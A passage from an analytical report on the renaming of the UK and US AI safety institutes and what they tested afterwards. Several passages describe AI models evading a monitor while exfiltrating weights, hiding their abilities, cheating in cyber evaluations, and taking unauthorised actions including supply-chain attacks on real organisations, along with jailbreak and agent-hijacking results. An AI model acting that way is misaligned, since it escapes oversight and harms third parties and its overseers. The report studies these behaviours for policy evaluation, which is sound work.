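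American pressure cannot explain the whole delay, though. Later in 2025 ministers decided on a broader bill, to be introduced in a parliamentary session likely to start after May 2026. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* mentions the wish to align with the United States and fears of deterring investment, but also a dispute with artists over copyright, which ministers now wanted the bill to settle. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, linked the missing bill to the renaming, asking why the government was so reluctant to put safety duties into law if it really was protecting safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

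Ministers continued to talk about safety after the renaming. In July 2025, Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the government had formed the AI Security Institute because safety in AI was very important.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four principles, including independent verification, after confirming that attackers had probably used AI against the welfare ministry. He still would not commit to a law, as Khan (2026) complained the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*. By then more than two years had passed without the bill, a period that included two prime ministers and a marked change of tone.

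Britain also had a trade reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* links the refusal to sign in Paris and the delay of the bill to hopes of escaping American tariffs. The two governments also wanted a technology agreement. MLex's *UK, US officials meet to discuss AI, tech and trade* (2025) reports that Kyle, who had just become business and trade secretary, was in Washington on 8 September 2025 to discuss the agreement's AI section with Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, two senior White House technology officials.

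Britain and the United States completed the agreement during Trump's state visit later that month. In it they called AI "the defining technology of our age" and planned to cooperate on AI infrastructure and give researchers access to computing power, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained. They also intended the UK institute and CAISI to work together on testing methods and exchange staff. Britain thus gained something from good relations, but the agreement doesn't show that Washington had asked for the UK institute's new name or rewarded it. Seven months had passed since Munich, and much else had happened between the two countries.

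### The American months

In the United States, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. The Commerce Department later wrote that Lutnick had announced his reform of the institute "under the direction of President Trump". No British document links the UK renaming so directly to a political leader's wishes.

Before the US institute was renamed, insiders expected the administration to dissolve it, according to a Mashable article reposted by CCStartup (2025). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February, when NIST also had no permanent director, according to another Fortune article (2025). But in the week of the Paris summit, the institute chose Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator, which suggested that it would survive. Transformer doubted that Scale would have agreed if it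 had expected the institute to close, because Kratsios, a former Scale executive, was helping to write Trump's AI policy.

The aversion to the word "safety" predated the Trump administration. In 2024, while Biden was still president, a House committee approved a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", according to Axios. Members of both parties were evidently comfortable with a name that left out "safety", although reliability is part of what engineers mean by it.

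Trump's officials took a long time to remove "safety" from the institute's name. Axios reported that the name they were considering on 29 May still contained the word, and that the draft announcement also kept the institute's international role. Lutnick announced a different name five days later. If removing "safety" had been a firm aim since January, it probably would not have been in a draft at the end of May. Someone decided late to remove it, and the reason is not public.

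FedScoop saw the new name as a sign that the administration wanted to put its own mark on AI policy, emphasizing rapid development instead of safety. The politics of that week support this interpretation. Republican senators were rewriting a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* covered this fight and the new name in the same issue.

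The issue also reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Gov, a service with looser guardrails for American defence and intelligence agencies. At the same time, Anthropic was campaigning against the ban on state laws, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with the company. A proponent of co-option could cite Claude Gov, as AI Now had cited similar deals before the British change, but the developers had no single position that Lutnick could have adopted.

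### Allies kept "safety" at home

On the day of the British announcement, Transformer predicted that others would "soon follow suit". This prediction is a fair test of the realignment explanation, because if pressure from Washington was enough to change an institute's name, other close US allies should have renamed theirs too.

| Country | National body in December 2025 | "Safety" in its English name | Signed the Paris declaration |
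|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Dropped in February 2025 | No |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Dropped in June 2025 | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Kept | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Kept | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Kept | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Kept | Yes |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Chosen for a new body in November 2025 | Yes |
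| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | Never had it | Yes |

Most other countries with AI safety institutes did not rename them. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia all kept their institutes' names, even though they depend on the United States for their defence and Trump threatened or imposed tariffs on all four in 2025. Canada probably had more to fear from his trade policy than Britain did.

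Australia is the most telling case because it had no existing institute to rename. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, after the UK and US had both dropped that name. It could have adopted either of their new names without having to explain a change.

France is a less clear case. It created its institute on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the British renaming, and put *sécurité* in the title. The French use this word for road safety as well as national security, so translating it as "security" makes the choice look more pointed than it was.

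These cases count against the idea that allies simply obeyed Washington, but they don't rule out that Britain in particular was realigning with it. The UK institute was the first and best known of its kind, and it grew out of a summit that Vance had just mocked, so the new administration may have been more aware of its name than of the others. Britain was also the only ally in the table that joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris. Its government seems to have wanted to be closer to the United States on AI than the others did, perhaps as much from its own preference as from pressure.

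The allies did drop "safety" from the name of their shared network. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. In their mission statement, the members hoped for "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

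The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributed the network's new name to its "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* described the renaming as part of a trend.

The network's members may have dropped "safety" from its name to keep the Americans comfortable. The United States belonged to the network, it would have been awkward for CAISI to keep attending meetings of "AI safety institutes", and the new name's emphasis on measurement resembles NIST's language. For Japan or Canada, renaming a joint body was a small concession. But the old name had also become inaccurate, because two prominent members were no longer called safety institutes and some, such as the European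 Union's AI Office, never had been. The network seems to have continued its work much as before. It later met in Seoul to discuss good practice in evaluation, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* still mentions the former name.

In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI and denied acting under pressure from the Trump administration, Transformer reported. The timing alone would make this look like realignment as well, even though the European Union signed the declaration that Britain rejected.

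### Pressure, opportunity or shared belief

The dates rule out some explanations. Labour's arrival in government was not enough by itself to change the British name, and Vance's speech came too late to have set the change in motion. Trump's return came before both renamings and could have caused both. In the American case, there is also an official statement that the president directed the reform, so the evidence is not limited to timing.

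The timing is much weaker evidence in the British case, because at least three explanations fit the same dates. First, American officials might have made it known that they disliked the old name, or British ministers might have feared this without being told. Second, people in London might already have wanted to separate catastrophic risks from arguments about bias, and Trump's victory gave them a good moment to do it. This is plausible because the institute had been losing interest in bias since 2024. Third, British and American politicians might have independently concluded that the word "safety" frightened investors and started arguments about free speech. Obernolte's bill and the title of the French summit both suggest that this view was spreading before Trump took office.

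Documents from the autumn of 2024 and the following January could show which of these explanations is right. A draft of the new British name from before the American election would be strong evidence against pressure from Trump, and a record of his advisers raising the subject would be equally strong evidence for it. Burnham has decided to keep the name, even though he now speaks about human control in terms that Vance would have disliked. That decision is weak evidence either way, because a government may keep a name just to avoid the trouble of changing it again.

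## What the UK institute worked on after the change

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is the first full account of the institute's work under its new name. It came out on 6 May 2025, less than three months after Kyle's speech in Munich. In it, AISI still used the word "safety", describing itself as the world's largest government team "dedicated to AI safety and security research". Kyle instead emphasised security, saying the agenda explained how the institute was protecting national security and laying "a secure foundation to use AI to deliver positive change", according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

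### From four areas to six

In February 2024 the institute's tests covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It named six areas of risk in the agenda and moved safeguards to a separate list of "solutions" that also included control and alignment.

| Area in February 2024 | Nearest equivalent in May 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse | Crime was new |
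| Societal impacts | Societal resilience and human influence | Bias disappeared; tracking how people use AI was new |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems | Kept, with research on control and alignment beside it |
| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Kept, as a solution and not a risk |

Loss of control takes up a large part of the agenda, although the government had left it out of the February press release. AISI had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model had to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another model monitoring it. The institute also planned tests for models that deliberately hide their abilities. Its alignment team wanted to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence".

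Some of this work used methods from nuclear power and aviation. One was fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI safety organisations of discarding such methods, so their criticism doesn't apply to the whole institute. But the institute used fault trees to find ways an AI system might escape control, not to estimate how often a finished product would fail in ordinary use.

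Societal resilience was "a new research activity for 2025". The team would track how people and businesses used AI and look for large-scale risks such as overreliance, upheaval in the labour market, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and AI embedded in critical infrastructure. The last two resemble the ordinary malfunctions that the Center for AI Policy had expected the institute to neglect. However, the team planned to rely on usage data, interviews and case studies, which can show where people depend on AI but not how often a particular system fails.

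AISI used the term "societal resilience" before the renaming. An earlier version of its research page, on which the newest post dates from September 2024, already mentioned "societal resilience research". So when the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" on its website, as Politico reported, it was switching to a phrase its staff already used. This makes the edit weaker evidence of political pressure than it first seemed, although it doesn't explain why the institute also removed "unequal outcomes".

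None of the four ministerial texts of February 2025 contained a promise of independence, but that word also returned in May, when AISI called itself an "independent technical partner to labs".

### A count of publications

AISI's *Blog*, the institute's list of its posts, has 23 posts from the year before 14 February 2025 and 33 from the year after. The table below roughly compares the two years, counting each post once under the main subject of its title and one-line summary. A post about testing methods counts under a risk if it concerns only that risk. An undated post's position in the list determines its year. "Loss of control" includes AI's ability to do AI research, which the institute classes as autonomy in AISI's *About*.

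| Subject | 14 Feb 2024 to 13 Feb 2025 | 14 Feb 2025 to 13 Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2 (9%) | 7 (21%) |
| Misuse and safeguards | 3 (13%) | 7 (21%) |
| Societal impacts | 2 (9%) | 5 (15%) |
| General testing methods | 5 (22%) | 7 (21%) |
| Institute news, or several subjects at once | 11 (48%) | 7 (21%) |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

The institute published more on every kind of risk after the renaming, and misuse did not displace the other subjects. Of the posts about a particular risk, three out of seven covered misuse and safeguards in the first year, and seven out of 19 did in the second. Posts on loss of control rose from two to seven. The continuity explanation predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a security institute would study only criminals and terrorists.

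The numbers are small, and another reader could reasonably put several posts under different subjects. The institute was also growing. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, according to AISI, so more posts on a subject don't necessarily mean that it received a larger share of the effort. The list also omits the July 2025 announcement of a large fund for alignment research. Posts are a poor measure of output because only one covers the ten papers that AISI (2025) took to a single conference.

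Secrecy distorts the count more seriously, because the institute may not have posted about work it kept secret. It was testing models heavily in chemistry and biology, as its results in December 2025 showed, but no post in the second year was mainly about either field. In the agenda, the institute had declined to give any details of its work on dual-use science, and Kyle had already said that Britain would share some test results only with allies.

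The institute also changed what it published about individual models, which the count does not show. In November and December 2024 it described pre-release tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had run with the US institute. The next post on AISI's list to name a tested model in its title or summary came 11 months later, in November 2025, and was about whether several Claude models were misaligned. In between, the institute kept publishing methods and general findings, but outsiders learned less about particular products from its posts.

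### Two years of test results

On 18 December 2025 the institute published its first public analysis of trends across its tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, so it covers work from before and after the renaming. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the main subjects were cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. All of these have a counterpart in the 2023 plans.

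For most tasks, the institute ran each model 10 times and calculated how often it succeeded.

| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for a person with less than a year's experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% success |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |
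| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts (2022) | 60% above the experts |

The biology result is less impressive than it sounds. The questions were so hard that the experts scored only 38%, and a score 60% higher is about 61%. A study of people without a scientific background is more useful to a government worried about weapons. AISI asked them to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval (95%, if the institute used the usual level) ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was large even at the lower end.

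These are capability evaluations, with the limits that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. AISI warned that success in controlled tests might not carry over to the real world, where cost, delay and other obstacles matter. It also thought it might be underestimating what models could do, because it didn't always give them as much computing power or as many tools as a determined attacker would.

The safeguard tests show how ministers could present the institute's findings favourably. In one system, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals for many different harmful requests. Finding one in another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" and said that "huge strides" were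 being made.

The comparison covered only two systems and only requests about biological misuse. Within a single model, AISI found that a jailbreak for biological requests took five hours, while one for other harmful requests took 10 minutes. It also found large differences between companies and little sign that more capable models were better protected. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The ministry mentioned that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied, but its press release gave a more positive impression than the results did.

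### Persuasion, dependence and honesty

Bias no longer appeared in the institute's plans, but AISI still studied other social questions, including how AI models persuade people. In its persuasion studies, people discussed political issues with a model, and researchers measured how far their attitudes moved compared with a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and a small model with this training could rival a much more expensive one. Models also tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive, especially when researchers told them to fill the conversation with facts. The journal *Science* published the research in December 2025.

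A second project studied the use of chatbots in elections. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran two randomised trials and found that chatbots and internet searches both made people's beliefs more accurate, with almost identical effects. AISI noted that other studies had found more harmful effects, so its result does not settle whether chatbots spread misinformation.

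The election study fits poorly with a strong version of the realignment explanation, in which British ministers renamed the institute to keep it away from everything the Trump administration disliked. In September 2025, two months after the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk guidance, the institute published this research on whether chatbots misinform voters. Ministers with that aim would have had an obvious reason to drop it.

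The institute also studied emotional dependence on AI. AISI surveyed 2,028 people, a sample designed to match the UK census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. It also analysed posts made during service outages on a Reddit forum about AI companions. In one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their normal rate, and many users described anxiety or lost sleep. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so the Reddit data show that dependence exists but not how common it is.

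AISI's *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark for whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Chris Summerfield, the institute's research director for social questions, was one of the researchers. To learn how people ask, the team first collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, in five languages, and found that only 31% asked directly. Others asked whether their conversation partner was married, or requested a cupcake recipe to see if they would get one.

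The team then put these questions to 17 text models and six speech models. When users asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in the responses, and the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. A company could also sharply reduce disclosure by instructing the model not to disclose. When researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%.

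RealityTest is partly relevant to security, because fraudsters can use AI to impersonate people. But most of the uncertainty people reported was about customer service, which is an ordinary consumer protection issue. AISI also named the companies, and put all the Google models it tested among the least likely to disclose, even though it had announced a closer research partnership with Google DeepMind six months earlier.

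### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the institute launched a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at more than £15 million. By 20 February 2026 the total was over £27 million, for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

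The fund is among the best evidence that the institute kept working on loss of control. If the government had changed the name because it wanted to study only human attackers, it would have had little reason to raise millions of pounds for research on AI systems that disobey instructions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which had kept "Safety" in its name, also supported the fund.

The project's funding raises concerns about the institute's independence. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft joined at the same time, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the supporters. These companies sell AI, and some submit models to the institute for testing. The government also wrote that the partners might consider funding projects larger than the usual limit, which could give them some influence over what researchers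 study. But developers need alignment research whether or not a government examines their products, and public money alone would have paid for less of it. The arrangement would be more worrying if the companies were paying for tests of their own models.

### Hacking tests and an accident

In the year after the renaming, the institute published no posts that were mainly about how well AI models can hack. It published at least seven between mid-February and late October 2026. If the word "security" in the new name had caused this shift, it would probably have come sooner. The models' progress explains the timing better.

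At the end of 2025, models could often complete the first of nine stages in a simulated attack on a computer network, but rarely the second or third. In spring 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at such multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, it reported that the pace had quickened and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

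AISI also gave Chinese models more attention. In July 2026 it found that open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It also worked with the US centre to test China's Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models. This attention to Chinese AI fits the realignment explanation, but the leading open models were Chinese, so anyone studying software that criminals can download and alter would have had to test them anyway.

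High scores in these tests may overstate a model's abilities, because a model can receive credit for a task it got round instead of solving. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. However, finding a way to cheat may itself take skill.

One of the hacking tests went wrong on 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. In October the institute examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software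 or services that a target relies on.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor the tests in real time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that the institute could resume most of its evaluations around the start of October. The incident also shows that the institute's work does not divide neatly into security and safety. Staff were testing a tool that human attackers could use, which is a security concern, but the safety problem of loss of control arose when the tool chose targets that nobody had given it.

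In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening.

### Crime, bias and military use

Ministers had presented the criminal misuse team as the main change that came with the renaming, but the team was slow to publish. The May 2025 agenda described one of its first tests. The institute wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting auditors, and used a language model to grade the answers as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the test measured only whether a model complied in a single written answer, not whether the answer would help a criminal.

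In July 2025 the institute was still hiring for the team, according to AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*. That December it published its approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In early 2026, about a year after the minister's announcement, it published a method for measuring how much text-based models could help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. It may have shared more with police and the Home Office than it published.

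The institute's work on bias seems to have ended, at least in public. It published its studies of stereotyped images and career advice on 9 February 2024, five days before the first year of the count begins. No title or summary on AISI's list after that date mentions bias, though a paper on another subject could still contain a result about it. The institute is unlikely to be continuing this work in secret, because Kyle had publicly ruled the subject out and the agenda omits it.

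In its agenda, AISI proposed to study whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers helps or harms the people who take it. Its 2024 study of unequal treatment had also been about career advice, and researchers could answer both questions with much the same data by comparing results across social groups. But the new plan was about users' wellbeing and did not mention unequal treatment.

No title or summary on the list describes an assessment of AI for military use either. In the agenda, AISI named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner, but said that such partnerships helped it understand existing threats and how models' abilities might lead to real harm. This supports the protective reading of Kyle's ambiguous announcement but doesn't prove it. The armed forces would be unlikely to publish an assessment of their own systems, and the part of the agenda that the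 institute withheld, on dual-use science, is the closest to the laboratory's expertise.

Two published projects concerned the benefits of using AI. In February 2026 the institute described a pilot study it had carried out with the government's new Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity. It later shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced models to stay ahead of attackers. Both projects could encourage adoption, as the co-option explanation predicts, but neither involved approving a product for a buyer.

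### What the findings obliged developers to do

If the work largely continued, the co-option argument depends on whether the institute's results restrained anyone. The institute did find faults that companies could correct. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But they think its voluntary access to models has come under threat.

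A bad test result had no automatic consequence. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so finding one could not disqualify a model, and the government did not intend the trends report to make policy recommendations. In October 2026, after Burnham had promised to work towards standards for the most capable systems, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute thought developers most urgently needed, but added that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

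The trends report comes closer to what critics fear in a short passage on chemistry and biology, where AISI said that it continued to assess systems "relative to labs' own risk thresholds". This can be a useful check, because a company may be tempted to overlook it when its model crosses a limit the company set. But it also means that part of a public test measures a product against a standard its maker chose. Government departments set Britain's own thresholds for weapons risks, which could provide a different standard, but the report does not compare any model with them.

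## What the US centre tested and published after the change

In the 18 months after Lutnick renamed it, the US centre published at least six evaluations of Chinese models. It does not seem to have published any report devoted to an American model, as none appears on NIST's list of the centre's publications. The list leaves out one of the six evaluations, but journalists and members of Congress would probably have noticed a report on a leading American model.

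This was a change from late 2024, when the public could read about the joint British and American tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Lutnick's June 2025 task list covered both American and adversary systems, so it explains the new interest in Chinese models but not the lack of reports on American ones.

### DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI released a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

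| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1, averaged over 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models |
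| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

In the hijacking tests, an AI agent working for a user came across instructions designed to divert it from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The results would be useful to a company that wants an agent to read its email, but CAISI's announcement gives only the ratio of the failure rates, not the rates themselves. An agent that is 12 times as easy to hijack as the American one might fail in 12% of attacks where the American one fails in 1%, or in 60% where the American one fails in 5%.

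The jailbreak result matters most to a business that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek. It matters less for stopping a determined criminal, because they can download the model's weights and alter them until the model stops refusing harmful requests.

The political test was the most novel part. It required someone to decide which statements about China were misleading. Kyle had said that the UK institute's scientists did not make this kind of political judgement about bias. The American government gave its scientists the job of making such judgements, but directed the work at a foreign rival.

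Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested the products of only one foreign company, DeepSeek, so its results could support a warning about that company but not about foreign AI in general.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had been the most capable Chinese model when it came out the month before. It also tested the model for censorship. CAISI published its next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5.

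CAISI calculated the gap with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

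CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which may ease suspicion that it picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. It also used two tests whose questions were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

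This is a good answer to the charge of choosing tests after seeing the results, but how the tests were weighted is still open to argument. CAISI gave each of five subjects equal weight. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 came within about three points of GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks. In abstract reasoning, where CAISI listed only one benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Giving mathematics more weight would have produced a smaller gap. Keeping a test private protects against cheating, but it also makes the result harder to check because outsiders can't rerun the test.

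CAISI also published findings that favoured Chinese products, which is some evidence that national loyalty didn't determine its results. DeepSeek V4 cost less than the American comparison model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed the 2025 finding on cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it used worked on GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company. However, American closed models better resisted attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model.

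The GLM-5.2 report also covered the developer's business. The company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, and its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion in roughly the first half of 2026. These facts are relevant to Lutnick's task of assessing international competition, but not to whether the model is dangerous.

### Hacking and biology

The 2026 evaluations focused increasingly on hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on software but did not mention a criminal purpose, so a user could get much of the help by leaving out the motive.

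GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the answers complied and how detailed they were, but not whether they were correct. A long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure, even though it might have hindered a would-be attacker. The result is evidence about refusals, but a study of what novices achieve with the model would be better evidence of danger.

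The centre and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the test shows that the model could attack a small, badly protected business, but not that it could attack a well-guarded one.

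The joint team also ran ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used any of the flaws to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so with 20 of the 41 on average. Small differences on this test mean little, since the joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and CAISI's own report six days earlier gave it 21.4%.

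In September the centre assessed the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it was the "most cyber-capable open-weight" model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites this conclusion and reports tests by the researchers, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so an American company used the centre's finding in a comparison that favoured its own product. The co-option explanation predicts this kind of commercial benefit, though the danger to the public may be just as real.

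The centre used much the same method and studied much the same main subjects as the old institute, so the continuity explanation is right about much of the technical work. But comparing countries, estimating how many months China lags and checking for Chinese Communist Party propaganda were new, and came from the Trump administration's instructions.

### Agreements with American companies

The centre also kept working with American developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios called this a sharp change from the White House's emphasis on innovation without guardrails. It was less of a change for the centre, since Lutnick had told it eleven months earlier to make voluntary agreements with developers.

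That same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISI published some test results for American models as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. CAISI had tested versions without the outer layer of safeguards that protects the public ones, presumably with the developers' help. It also compared some American models' responses to dangerous requests.

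These scores give readers a fair idea of how well American models hack. Readers learn much less from them about what the government found when it examined an American model for its own sake, such as faults the developer had to correct or a reason to delay a release. The Kimi K3 assessment is even vaguer because its text gives averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

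NIST also lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. Under it, the centre supports the evaluation of models that the government is buying for USAi, an AI platform for federal agencies. This brought the centre closer to approving products. The agreement fits the co-option explanation better than research on weapons does, because a test result could help a company make a sale, though it could also prevent one. The buyers are civilian, and it is sensible to check a product before paying for it, so the tests should be judged mainly by how closely they resemble the work that agencies want the models to do.

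### DualChem

Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, made a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, before its first change of name. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026, after the second change of name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described how it works.

DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover processes that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one, because a careful attacker would probably ask this way. Most earlier tests used plainly harmful requests.

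Scale tested about 30 leading models. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they had identified a harmful use for it. The researchers did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected this.

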